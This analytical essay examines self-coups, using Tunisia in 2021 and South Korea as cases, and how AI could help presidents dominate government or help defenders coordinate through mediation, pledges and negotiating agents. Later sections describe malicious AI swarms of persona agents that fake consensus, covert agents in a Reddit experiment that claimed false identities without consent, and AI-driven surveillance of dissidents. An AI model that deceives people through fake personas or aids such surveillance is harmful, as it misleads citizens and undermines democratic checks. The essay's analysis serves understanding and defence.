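On 25 July 2021, after a day of protests over the economy and the handling of Covid-19, President Kais Saied dismissed Tunisia's prime minister and froze parliament for at least 30 days. He also declared himself the country's chief prosecutor. He relied on Article 80 of the constitution, which gave the president exceptional powers to deal with an imminent danger.

Article 80 also required parliament to stay in session during such an emergency, which is hard to reconcile with freezing it. Unlike South Korea's Article 77, it gave members no power to end the emergency by a vote. After 30 days, the Speaker or 30 members could ask the Constitutional Court whether the danger still existed. But Tunisia had no Constitutional Court, and the Carnegie Endowment (2021) notes that Saied used its absence to read the article broadly.

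Politicians had never managed to create the court. The president, parliament and a judicial council were each supposed to appoint four of its 12 judges, but for years the factions in parliament couldn't agree on enough candidates. Earlier in 2021 Saied refused to sign a law that would have lowered the number of votes required, arguing that the deadline for creating the court had passed, according to The National's *Tunisia* (2021). Lack of advice was hardly the problem, since each faction presumably knew the country needed a court but wanted one with judges it liked.

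Tunisia's parliament could not meet in defiance of the president. On 26 July its Speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, called on his supporters and the main party leaders to force their way into the building, but the army stopped them at the entrance, according to New Lines Magazine's *In Tunisia, It's Uncertain That Warming a Political Freeze Will Yield*. The soldiers in Tunis did what the president wanted, while those in Seoul were half-hearted in carrying out their orders to keep members out.

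Most parties in parliament called Saied's action unconstitutional, but they formed no joint response. Ghannouchi's Islamist party, Ennahda, denounced a coup but offered to talk. The Democratic Current, another opposition party, officially disagreed with Saied's reading of Article 80, yet one of its best-known members had endorsed the move, according to Informed Comment's *President Saied's 'constitutional coup' on 25 July was a dark day* (2021). Outside experts were also divided. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Constitutional or Unconstitutional* argues for interpreting the constitution in light of circumstances, while other commentators thought Saied had plainly broken it. Without a court to settle the matter, a general or civil servant who wanted to obey the law had no authoritative ruling to follow.

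Saied was also popular that night. People celebrated in the streets, and rioters had repeatedly attacked Ennahda's offices earlier in the day, according to ACRPS (2021), an Arab research centre in Doha. A call like Lee Jae-myung's for the public to come and protect parliament might have brought out a crowd that wanted it closed. Some of the people who could have stopped Saied agreed with him, so their inaction wasn't purely a failure to coordinate. A working court might not have changed the outcome, but it would have given his opponents a public decision to unite around.

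Members of the frozen parliament eventually met online in March 2022 and voted to end the emergency measures. Saied dissolved parliament the same day.

### Whether AI lets a president direct the whole executive branch

Officials in both countries received orders from a president and decided how to carry them out. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked in the Justice Department, argues that AI could take much of that discretion away from them.

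The American executive branch has nearly 3 million employees. If each made one decision a day that needed a minute of the president's attention, reviewing them all would take 50,000 hours a day. Presidents therefore concentrate on perhaps 20 or 30 issues and leave the rest to officials, who may misunderstand an instruction, delay it or never hear of it. Rozenshtein thinks this practical limit has constrained presidents more than the Constitution has.

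Rozenshtein describes a use of AI that he calls a "cognitive proxy". In his scenario, the White House trains an AI model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it can predict what the president would want. Agencies then run their memos, agendas and recommendations through the model, which flags anything that departs from those preferences. The model can also supply a presidential opinion on questions the president has never thought about, such as organic food labels. The president checks a sample of its decisions from time to time to keep it accurate.

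Some of the tools already exist. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation. It later used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein points out that the same technology could search every email and memo for signs of disloyalty.

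He describes four other ways AI could strengthen presidents. Fast-moving AI attacks could justify declaring emergencies more often, and automated surveillance could allow the government to punish every minor offence. Personalised propaganda could drown out critics, and secret military systems could finish an operation before Congress heard of it. In his October 2025 lecture, he expected AI to be building large software projects and producing advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest, and it was doing both by late 2026.

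A president who uses AI to run the government more tightly isn't necessarily a plotter. Voters elect presidents to carry out a programme, and Rozenshtein says AI could make government faster and less biased. But a president who did decide to break the constitution would already have the system in place. Foot-dragging by officials works best when their superiors can't tell it from ordinary slowness, and a system that reads every memo could make it much easier to detect.

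The cognitive proxy might work less well than he suggests. The president's speeches and posts may contain very little about wetlands permits, and spot checks are weak protection against mistakes. If the model misjudged the president's wishes in 2% of decisions, a president who checked 20 of them would have a 67% chance of finding no error, even though 20,000 of every million decisions would be wrong. But these errors wouldn't do much to stop a self-coup, which depends on a few orders that the president can give personally.

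Monitoring officials is also different from replacing them. A police chief whose emails the president can read may still refuse to block the doors of parliament, but would have to refuse openly, which takes more courage than stalling.

### Whether legislatures and courts could catch up

The other branches can use AI too. In LawAI's agenda, Rozenshtein and two colleagues ask whether AI could help Congress negotiate and draft laws quickly, and whether it could audit government AI systems without revealing secrets. They also ask which tools would help judges keep up with a faster executive.

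These tools would probably help most where the other branches lack information. Rozenshtein says congressional staff lack the expertise to evaluate the AI systems the executive uses, and good AI auditors could change that. Expertise might even give the other branches some extra authority. Courts often defer to the executive partly because its agencies know more than judges, and LawAI asks whether that justification would survive if judges had comparable expertise.

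Even if an AI adviser can draft a perfect bill in a minute, Congress can't pass it until a majority wants it. LawAI repeats an old observation that Congress is a "they" and not an "it", and adds that its members are more loyal to their parties than to Congress as an institution. Rozenshtein is similarly doubtful about his own proposals, because legislators and judges who understand AI well may still choose to defer to the president.

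Courts also have a problem with speed. Suppose a ministry's AI system dismisses 10,000 officials and closes their accounts in ten minutes. A judge who issues an order that afternoon is working very fast by normal standards, but has to undo the dismissals instead of preventing them. By then, some of the officials may have left vital posts, and the people who took over may be giving orders.

The most interesting idea in the agenda is to design government AI systems that automatically comply with court orders or report abuses to Congress. Courts are weak in the table above because they depend on other people to obey them, and such systems would reduce that dependence. A judge's order to restore the dismissed officials, for example, would take effect without a minister's cooperation. But the executive buys and runs these systems, so a president preparing a self-coup would want to switch off automatic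 compliance and reporting. Automatic compliance would also make a captured court more dangerous, because nobody could ignore its unlawful orders.

### How equal access is in practice

Symmetric access doesn't guarantee equal use, where each side consults its adviser and has the staff, data and permission to make the advice useful. It also doesn't give the sides equal authority, where each may lawfully do what its adviser recommends. In July 2021, Tunisia's parliament could have had equal access and equal use and still been locked out of its building.

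Access is fairly equal for anyone who can pay. Companies sell most of their leading models to the public, so an opposition party or a newspaper can consult much the same system as a ministry. The main exception in the United States is early access. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. If a much better model appeared every 90 days, the executive could have a better one than everyone else for a third of the time. Access for testing doesn't necessarily allow White House staff to ask the model for political advice, but outsiders can't easily check how it is used. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the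 framework, according to The Information.

AI use is less equal, and the executive branch leads. Rozenshtein reports that the number of uses of generative AI in the federal government grew ninefold in a year, and that the Defense Department awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025. With Project Maven, the department's AI system for analysing video, 20 people can do work that used to require 2,000. Still, the executive's lead is smaller than these figures suggest. According to LawAI's May 2026 agenda, the most advanced AI had not yet transformed the executive branch, and governments adopt software slowly.

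Congress and the courts have fewer tasks to automate and less technical help. Rozenshtein wants Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency it closed in 1995, and to give courts access to independent AI experts. Judges also have good reasons to be careful, because they owe the parties their own judgement and because private advice from an outside system could raise some of the same concerns as a private conversation with one side.

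Presidents and legislators have unequal authority by design. If an adviser recommends sending troops to parliament, a president can give the order alone. But a member of South Korea's National Assembly who is advised to lift martial law has to get into the chamber, find 150 colleagues who will vote the same way, and then wait for the president to comply.

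## How AI could make joint defence cheaper

Finding 150 colleagues who will vote the same way takes effort even when nobody is blocking the door. Defenders have to work out what the others want, agree on what to do and trust one another to do it. The effort this takes, known as *coordination costs*, grows quickly with the number of people. If each of ten institutions spoke privately with every other, they would need 45 conversations, or 22.5 hours at half an hour each. With an intermediary they all trusted, they would need only ten conversations, and an AI intermediary could hold all ten at once.

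Transaction costs are the costs of finding, making and enforcing a deal. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost very little and everyone's rights were clear, people could reach the best outcome by making deals. Obadia (2026) writes in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA that AI is now "collapsing" these costs.

Joint defence takes effort at several stages. Defenders have to notice a violation, agree that it is one, learn who else would act, make that willingness common knowledge, settle on a plan, commit to it and carry it out. AI could help at each stage, but the experiments so far cover only a few of them, mostly with volunteers who had nothing to lose.

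### Noticing a violation and agreeing that it is one

Noticing that a leader is gradually removing checks on their power mostly requires reading the appointments, budget lines and amendments used to do it. Few people have time to follow these, but AI can read them all. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) gives an early example from Brazil, where activists launched a project in 2016 whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes the results for anyone to check.

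Chenoweth (2025), in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, reports a case closer to a struggle for power. After Russian elections in 2018, activists used an algorithm to search footage from polling-station cameras, perhaps millions of hours. They had trained it on how people normally move when putting a ballot in a box, and it flagged anyone who moved differently. The activists found hundreds of cases of apparent ballot stuffing. The government then stopped releasing the footage.

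Any plotter who controls the records can respond in the same way. AI reduces the work of reading documents, but somebody still has to get hold of them.

Page expects easier access to knowledge to shift power towards citizens, provided that AI models serve the people who use them and the companies behind them have little influence over the answers. The essay also describes an opposite scenario, in which a state assigns an AI agent to watch every citizen. Page cites an experiment with around 3,000 people, in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false. They improved about as much as people who used ordinary internet searches. AI may therefore save people effort without making them better informed than a determined searcher already was.

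Agreeing that an act is a violation is harder. In the earlier example, each of ten defenders had an 80% chance of judging a decree unlawful, so a defender who was certain it was unlawful saw only a 13% chance that the other nine agreed. If a clear public analysis raised the 80% to 95%, that chance would rise to 63%. AI could draft the analysis within minutes of the decree and answer each institution's objections. But even if AI produces most of the analysis, someone the defenders all already listen to, such as a bar association or a retired chief justice, needs to publish it.

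### Learning who else would act

Defenders sometimes learn by luck that the police are disobeying orders. When Slobodan Milošević tried to steal an election in Serbia in 2000, the police received an order to fire on demonstrators and pretended not to hear it. Chenoweth told a conference at Columbia University in April 2025 that activists knew this because they had stolen walkie-talkies, heard the order and saw that nobody carried it out. They declared victory, and Milošević resigned.

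Defenders usually have to ask each other who would join them, and asking is dangerous. A colonel who asks another colonel whether he would refuse an order reveals his own doubts. A trusted intermediary reduces this risk by taking each answer privately and disclosing nothing until enough people are willing to refuse.

Suppose ten officials each tell the intermediary how many others would have to resist before they would. Two need three others, two need four, two need five and one needs six. Another two will resist only if everyone else does, and one never will. Nobody is willing to go first, so left to themselves they all obey. But the first seven can resist together, because each would then be joined by six others, and none of them needs more than six.

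People can do that arithmetic without AI. An AI system would be more useful for handling non-numerical conditions, such as "only if the court has ruled and the navy stays in port". It could interview each official, identify when two of them are waiting for each other, and ask whether they would accept a weaker condition.

Instead of asking each other what they would do, defenders could use AI to predict it. *The Algorithmic Hand* (Peixoto, 2025) mentions Parlex, a tool the British government has adopted that predicts how members of parliament will respond to a proposed policy from their past contributions. The executive has this tool, but an opposition party could presumably build something similar from public records. However, a member's speeches about pensions are probably a poor guide to what that member would do if soldiers were outside the building. Also, as the earlier example of two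 private advisers showed, a member who sees an accurate forecast that others will give in has a reason to give in too.

Peixoto also proposes tools that don't yet exist at scale. One would monitor legislative calendars and news for moments when public pressure could change a decision, and estimate how much difference more effort would make. Another would find groups that rarely work together but want the same thing. A third would keep a public ledger of contributions, so that people could see others doing their share before doing their own. The ledger seems well suited to citizens phoning their representatives, but much less so to army officers, because it would give the plotters a list of people to arrest.

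### Pledges that take effect together

An *assurance contract* is a pledge that takes effect only if enough other people make it too. Some crowdfunding sites work this way, charging supporters only if a project reaches its target. The National Popular Vote compact among some American states uses the same idea. Each member promises its electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, but the promise takes effect only once the members together hold a majority of the electoral votes.

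In the earlier example, ten defenders must all act, and each holds back unless they think each of the others is at least 82% likely to join in. With a pledge that takes effect only when all ten have signed, a defender who signs gets 7 if all the others sign and 2 otherwise. Signing is never worse than refusing, however pessimistic the defender is about the others.

This works only if an unsuccessful pledge stays secret, since a ruler who found the list could punish everyone on it. The intermediary would therefore keep the signatures private until there were enough, then publish them all at once. Publishing them would also make the defenders' willingness common knowledge. AI adds little to this step, since a radio station could publish the list just as well.

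In this game, each defender who sees the ten signatures expects the other nine to act, and then does best by acting too, so nobody needs to enforce the pledge.

If six of the ten defenders are enough, a pledge that takes effect only at six signatures removes the fear of acting alone. A defender may still be tempted to get 8 instead of 7 by letting others sign. With these payoffs, a self-interested defender signs if each of the others is less than about 70% likely to sign, and otherwise doesn't.

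The organisers could ask exactly six defenders and require all six to sign, so that nobody could rely on a substitute. But if each has a 20% chance of secretly siding with the ruler, the chance that all six are loyal is 26%. If the organisers ask ten instead, the chance that at least six are loyal is 97%. Asking more people therefore protects against disloyalty but makes free riding easier.

The law also limits who can sign such pledges. Parties, unions and professional associations usually can, but a judge can't promise how to rule on a case the court hasn't heard, and officers who agree among themselves to disobey may be charged with mutiny. Officers can each state publicly that they will follow the law, but the others learn less from that, because most officers would say the same whatever they intended to do.

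### Terms that everyone can sign

Willing defenders may still want different things. One party might demand the president's removal while another only wants the decree withdrawn. Human mediators can help, but they need time and can talk to only a few people at once.

The best evidence on AI mediation comes from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), a team mostly at Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes their system, the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

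Participants worked in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes privately writing an opinion. One language model then wrote many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predictions in a simulated election to decide which statements to show the group. The members ranked those statements and privately criticised the winner. The system used their criticisms to write new statements, which the members also ranked. Each question took about 15 minutes.

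To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers divided 439 people into 75 groups and chose one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for every statement their group liked best. Participants still preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were somewhat longer, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers allowed for length.

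A 56% preference is only a modest advantage over an amateur mediator with a few minutes to write. The AI's speed may matter more. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the system, the AI wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

Criticism improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Members' opinions also moved closer together after AI mediation, which didn't happen when people exchanged views directly.

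This is encouraging for defenders who want to agree, but the experiment differed greatly from a constitutional crisis. Participants didn't commit to any action by approving a statement, and none of them stood to gain from deadlock. Tessler and colleagues say that the method requires people to take part in good faith, but a party leader who had secretly accepted a favour from the ruler could object to every draft. The later essay reports that the system gave minority views more than their proportional weight after the round of criticism, which might make such obstruction easier.

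Defenders would also need to think about the rule for choosing a statement. Suppose four defenders rate one draft 9, 9, 9 and 3 out of 10, and another 6, 6, 6 and 6. The first draft has the higher average, but if each defender will sign only a draft they rate at 5 or above, only the second gets all four signatures. The essay mentions an experimental rule, used in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, based only on the view of the most dissatisfied person. That rule would suit a coalition that needs every member.

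A mediator would have had little to do in Seoul, because the constitution already specified the motion for members to pass. Tunisia's divided parties needed a mediator more, and a quickly drafted text that they could all accept might have helped, if they had wanted it.

### Paying the favoured defender to resist

When the ruler robs A and rewards B, the two need a payment from A to B as well as an agreed text. A gains 5 from a joint challenge and B loses 2, so any payment between 2 and 5 leaves both better off than if they had given in.

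| After the ruler violates A's rights | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups give in | 2 | 9 |
| Joint challenge, no payment | 7 | 7 |
| Joint challenge, A pays B 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Joint challenge, A pays B 4.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 |

A binding payment of 3 turns the conflict of interest back into a coordination problem. B should then join if it thinks the chance that A will challenge is above one half, and A should challenge if it thinks the chance that B will join is above one third. An assurance contract could remove each side's remaining doubt about whether the other will act.

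But the ruler can make a counter-offer. If A has promised B 3, the ruler can win B back by adding slightly more than 1 to its reward. That leaves the ruler with almost 7, which is still more than the 6 it gets from respecting everybody's rights. If A has promised 4.5, the ruler would have to add more than 2.5 and end up with less than 5.5, so it does better by leaving both groups alone. To deter the ruler, A's payment therefore has to be between 4 and 5.

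The ruler also needs to know about the deal before deciding whether to violate anyone's rights. A ruler who has already violated A's rights gets 0 if the groups resist together, and so would give up almost all of the 8 to prevent it, which is more than A can match.

Both groups have a good reason to sign early if neither knows which one the ruler will favour. Under divide and conquer, each has an even chance of getting 2 or 9, an average of 5.5. If the deal deters the ruler, each gets 8 and nobody pays anything. A group that already expects to be the favourite has no such reason, and a president's own party will often be in that position.

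B must also believe that A will pay, because A would rather keep the money once the challenge has succeeded. If A has promised 3, B should join only when it thinks the chance that A will pay is more than two thirds. A could pay in advance, but then B might take the money and give in anyway. A neutral party could hold the money and release it only after both groups had challenged, as long as the ruler couldn't seize it first.

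Defenders have one advantage over plotters, whose promises no court will enforce. A payment between defenders falls due only if the constitution survives, and the courts should then still be working, so a lawful contract between them could be quite credible.

Many of the most useful deals would be unlawful, though. In most legal systems, paying a general or a judge to do their duty is bribery, even if the duty is to protect the constitution. Private organisations have more freedom. Law firms could set up a fund to cover the losses of whichever firm the government targeted next. Promising not to take one another's clients would be riskier, because competition law may forbid it. Political parties can offer each other policies or ministries, but they generally have to rely on their reputations to make these promises believable.

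For officials, the lawful equivalent is a statute that promises reinstatement and back pay to anyone who loses a job for refusing an unlawful order. This works like a side payment from the whole country. Suppose an official expects refusing to cost a year's salary and thinks the constitution has a 60% chance of surviving. If back pay is guaranteed when the constitution survives, the expected cost falls to 0.4 years' salary. AI could help draft the law, but the legislature would have to pass it before the crisis.

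### AI agents that negotiate for people

Working out one payment between two groups is easy, but ten defenders with different fears and legal limits might need a package of dozens of promises. AI could make that package much easier to find. Forethought describes automated negotiation in which agents bargain for each party, a trusted neutral system mediates, and together they find complicated deals in minutes.

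Krier makes a more ambitious case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the AI agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a price for accepting the pollution. Today, organising such a coalition would take the residents so much time and effort that the factory might face no organised opposition.

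Unlike people resisting a self-coup, the residents can sue if the factory breaks the deal. No outside authority can enforce a contract with a ruler, so the ruler can always break it. Krier acknowledges this problem, which the economist Daron Acemoglu discusses as the "political Coase theorem". Krier suggests that public records of agreements and automated audits of government would give rulers more to lose by breaking their promises. That seems plausible for a leader who has to face voters again, but less so for one who is trying to avoid another election.

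Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, are more cautious about agents in consumer markets. They expect much lower costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but also new problems such as congestion. If contacting people is free, an opposition leader might receive 10,000 well-written offers of help in an hour and not notice the one from the head of the army.

A message can also be less convincing when it takes little effort to send. A reader commenting on Krier's essay points out that some transaction costs are useful because overcoming them shows what people really want. For example, a petition that volunteers carried door to door for months shows that many people care about its cause, while one that AI agents assembled overnight may show only that signing took no effort. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), an article on referendums and other citizen-initiated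 votes, raises a related worry. It predicts that AI will make these votes cheaper and more frequent by drafting laws and improving mobilisation, but will weaken deliberation, civil society and trust.

Research on AI agents that bind themselves is at an early stage. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces CT-Bench, a test of whether self-interested language-model agents can cooperate when they can write contracts. The agents bargain over several resources, so a deal can benefit both sides, unlike an argument over how to divide a dollar. The test is useful for studying commitment, but it resembles a market more than a constitutional crisis, where software can't make a cabinet minister resign the way it can make an agent hand over a resource it has promised.

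An agent's promise is also reliable only if the agent has the authority to commit the people it represents. If an opposition party's agent agrees to a joint motion, the party's members still have to vote for it. A leader who wants to keep control would probably let the agent propose terms but not accept them, so the negotiation could move no faster than the leader approved each change.

### Carrying out the plan

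Once defenders have a plan, much of the remaining work is administrative. Somebody has to draft the court filings, tell thousands of people where to go, answer their questions and change the arrangements when the police close a road. AI agents can already do a lot of this, and they could help busy people take part.

Chenoweth, who directs the Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard, brought together activists, social scientists and technologists in December 2024 to discuss such uses. The participants suggested chatbots that could mediate disputes within a movement and introduce it to possible allies. They also proposed AI exercises in which one side plays the government, and small models that would still work if the authorities shut down the internet.

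The workshop followed a run of defeats for nonviolent movements. In the April 2025 talk, Chenoweth said that nonviolent campaigns to remove a government or win independence had succeeded about twice as often as armed ones over the last 125 years, but that their success rate had fallen especially fast in the last ten. Chenoweth thinks governments have learned from earlier movements. They train soldiers not to sympathise with protesters, pay their inner circle in advance and encourage divisions among their opponents. Chenoweth argues that movements should not leave AI to those governments and the technology industry.

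*AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports on a second workshop, held in December 2025. Participants broadly agreed that movements should start using AI now, mainly for laborious tasks such as summarising information and organising outreach. They wanted people to remain responsible for strategy but were less united on how far AI should influence it, partly because models can invent facts, miss local circumstances and flatter their users. An activist who acts on a confident but wrong answer could be risking their life.

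Participants also agreed that AI can't replace personal relationships. Some feared that automating routine work would deprive new organisers of the practice they need. But those who had used chatbots to contact supporters were surprised by how many people responded well, even when they knew they weren't talking to a human. The practitioners suspected that people liked replies that addressed what they had said. This fits Cason and Mui's finding that open conversation produces far more joint resistance than a yes-or-no message. However, a supporter chatting with software isn't necessarily building trust in another supporter.

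Activists are already trying out other uses. During the Venezuelan government's crackdown in 2024, AI-generated newscasters were used to report on the repression, which presumably spared human presenters the danger of appearing on screen. If so, AI can reduce the personal risk of resistance as well as the effort.

These examples show that activists can use the tools, but there is little evidence yet about whether the tools help them win. Chenoweth and colleagues have called for rigorous evaluations and said one would take place in the autumn and winter of 2026. The workshops were also about popular movements, which recruit in public and can change tactics freely, so the lessons apply more readily to parties and civil society groups than to a supreme court or a general staff.

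Peixoto doubts that agreement among citizens is enough even in ordinary politics. Universal background checks for gun buyers, for example, have broad support in the United States, but legislation has stalled. Peixoto therefore wants AI to help people pressure institutions as well as agree with each other. But he warns that those who feel threatened will probably have comparable tools first and use them more effectively.

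### What cheaper communication leaves unchanged

Some conflicts of interest remain however much the parties negotiate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives the example of firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm's automation harms the others through the market for their products, so they would all gain from an agreement to automate less. But each firm does better by automating more, whatever the others do, so the agreement fails even if negotiating costs nothing. A favoured defender is in much the same position when nobody can make a side payment binding.

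Better communication can also remove only part of the fear of punishment. Suppose a challenge has only a 60% chance of success even if every defender joins, and each defender would gain 5 if it succeeded and lose 12 if it failed, perhaps by going to prison. Joining is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 12, or −1.8 on average. Even a perfect assurance contract, which guarantees that everyone joins, wouldn't change that result. A better plan could make joining worthwhile if it raised the chance of success above 71%, and so could a law that protected participants.

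Disagreement about the constitution can survive mediation too. A system that looks for widely acceptable wording may find a sentence that everybody can sign because they interpret it differently. In July 2021, all of Tunisia's parties could have agreed that the president must respect the constitution, but so could President Saied, who claimed to be acting under Article 80. To resist him together, the parties needed to agree on what Article 80 allowed.

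The last obstacle is a lack of legal authority. Agents could have negotiated a joint motion among Tunisia's parties in minutes, and every member could have promised to vote for it, but the vote could not legally have ended the emergency.

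## How plotters can disrupt joint defence

When easier communication lets officials resist together, plotters can sometimes break up the whole group by frightening off one member. Of the ten officials in the last section, seven could resist together. Two of those seven needed at least three companions, two needed four, two needed five and one needed six. If the plotters frighten off an official who needed three, the other six have only five companions each, so the one who needed six drops out. The remaining five then have four companions each, so the two who needed five drop out too. The last three have only two companions each and also give up, because each needed at least three.

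Plotters can therefore break up the whole group by scaring one person, or by convincing the other six that somebody has backed out even if no one has. Defenders have the harder job because they must find one another, often in public, and each must come to trust several others. Plotters only need to create doubt, which they can do by watching defenders' communications, faking signals of support, or cutting defenders off from each other when they need to act together.

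### Watching defenders' communications

Plotters who know who is talking to whom can threaten or bribe people before enough of them have agreed to act. In the laboratory, rulers who could read the responders' messages used them to choose targets. Surveillance can hinder joint defence even when nobody reads the messages, because people who think someone is watching may not send any. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* compares this to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching.

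An AI system needs only computing power to read a population's messages. If analysts did the work at 500 messages a day each, a government would need 20,000 of them to read ten million a day, and any of them might leak or refuse. Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that authorities have already used facial recognition to identify and punish protesters, and that China's Communist Party has built AI tools to monitor critical posts. The article also predicts that AI surveillance will deter future opposition. This is plausible, but the article doesn't measure how many people avoid protesting because of surveillance.

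Surveillance errors limit how plotters can use the results. Suppose a system watches a million people, of whom 1,000 are organising resistance. If it detects 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else, it produces a list of 10,890 names, only 900 of them correct. Plotters who need to succeed by morning can't investigate everyone on the list, though a dictator with years to spare could. Arresting the wrong officers might also turn loyal units against the plotters.

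Surveillance can also help a ruler avoid a confrontation. In the model in *Conflict, Information, and Regime-Change*, information helps authoritarian rulers detect and address discontent, but it also helps citizens coordinate. A president who learns that officers are angry about their pay, for example, can increase it before asking them to do anything unlawful.

Defenders can encrypt their messages, but encryption often leaves a record of who contacted whom, and it doesn't protect them from a recipient who informs on them. Meeting in person leaves no written message, but phones and cameras may still record who was there, and a group that has to meet face to face can't grow quickly. Defenders who agree on plans in advance need to communicate less in a crisis, but they must first meet unnoticed or have a lawful reason to meet openly.

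Chenoweth and colleagues report that participants in the second Harvard workshop on AI and democracy movements wanted movements to design their AI tools on the assumption that opponents are watching, and to own or control the systems they rely on as far as possible. If an intermediary privately records which officials would resist, and on what conditions, those records would be extremely valuable to the plotters.

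### Faking and flooding signals of support

Plotters can disrupt joint defence without convincing anyone of anything false. In the game with one ruler and two groups, a defender should challenge if the chance that the other defender will join is above one in six. Suppose a defender receives calls to resist, and a genuine call means that its sender will act. If the plotters send more than five forged calls for every genuine one, the chance that any call is genuine falls below one in six, and the defender does best to ignore them all.

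Digital signatures would defeat these forgeries by letting recipients check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. But recipients need to know beforehand which key belongs to whom, and a captured general can be forced to sign a message. Even a valid signature on a promise is little evidence that the sender will keep it.

In Barberà and Jackson's (2016) model of revolt, a large crowd shows how many people are willing to take a risk, which posts on social media may fail to do. Protests can therefore be a necessary step towards a revolt even when everybody is online. AI makes this difference larger, because software can write a million posts but can't physically join a protest.

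In their model, a population may be able to revolt when people know either very little or a lot about each other's wishes, but unable to when each person knows the wishes of only a few others. Someone who happens to know several unwilling neighbours may give up, even though the wider population would have supported a revolt. Defenders who retreat into small, trusted groups to escape forgeries may face the same problem.

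### Coordinated AI personas

The forgeries could come from large groups of AI agents posing as different people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories and work towards shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts tended to repeat the same message, so platforms could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Agents that each have their own slang, interests and posting hours are harder to catch.

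Schroeder and colleagues are especially worried about faked consensus. A swarm could post the same opinion in many communities, in each community's own style, so that people think most others hold it. In a self-coup, this would serve the same purpose as a calm announcement on captured radio. A soldier who sees old friends, local football fans and fellow veterans all accepting the new government may conclude that resistance is hopeless. Swarms could also harass judges and journalists until they withdraw from public life, or gradually build distrust in courts and election officials until emergency rule seems reasonable.

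Under symmetric access, defenders could run swarms of their own. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that this would restore the balance, because outrage and fear spread more easily than careful argument and because honest groups won't impersonate people. Another reason for doubt is that if both sides flooded the same platform with invented supporters, the result would mostly be disbelief. That may be enough for plotters, but defenders need people to believe what they hear from each other.

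There is much less evidence that such campaigns work than the description suggests. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human operators, which they predict AI could remove. They also note that the operation may have had aims other than persuasion.

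Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to run campaigns together first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility while AI supplies volume and translation. One state-backed campaign already published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. These findings show a gain for propagandists, but they don't measure whether anybody's politics changed.

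Simulations give a reason for caution about assuming that a message has more influence when it comes from more sources. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) describes a simulated platform on which AI agents with assigned personalities wrote short posts and voted on each other's. The agents' vocabulary converged, but a message from several sources had no reliable advantage over the same amount of exposure to one source. People might respond differently from AI agents. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates a whole campaign and compares its audience with a matched audience that the campaign didn't reach. This is useful for testing designs and detectors, but its audience is also artificial.

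Covert agents have at least taken part in real discussions. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses how agents used claimed identities to sound authoritative in comments from what appears to be the Reddit experiment that Davidson described to Filan. The researchers ran that experiment without the participants' informed consent and later discontinued it. However, arguing about an opinion with a stranger is very different from convincing a colonel that his colleagues have surrendered.

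Platforms can look for suspicious coordination, but genuine resistance can look the same. When thousands of people suddenly urge each other to go to parliament, a detector may wrongly flag them as a swarm and hide their posts. Proof that an account belongs to a real person would help, but Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online lack identification, and that rules requiring real names endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest letting people prove that they are human without revealing who they are. Even then, plotters could hijack accounts or pay their owners.

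Ten heads of institutions can avoid most of this by phoning someone whose voice and habits they know and asking a question only that person could answer. Junior officers and ordinary citizens depend much more on public signals, so faked consensus endangers them more.

### Blocking channels at the decisive hour

After Myanmar's 2021 coup, the authorities shut down the internet to stop people from organising on Facebook. Chenoweth says that when they had done something terrible to an activist, they restored it, let the news spread, and then shut it off again. People learned what might happen to them but couldn't plan a response.

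In Seoul, Lee Jae-myung's livestream reached the public because the networks were still working. If they had failed at 10:30 p.m., many assembly members would still have known where to go, but fewer citizens might have come to help them get inside. A blackout would also have cut off any defender who relied on an AI adviser running in a distant data centre. The president might have kept a separate government network, in which case the defenders would have lost equal access to AI advice just when they needed it.

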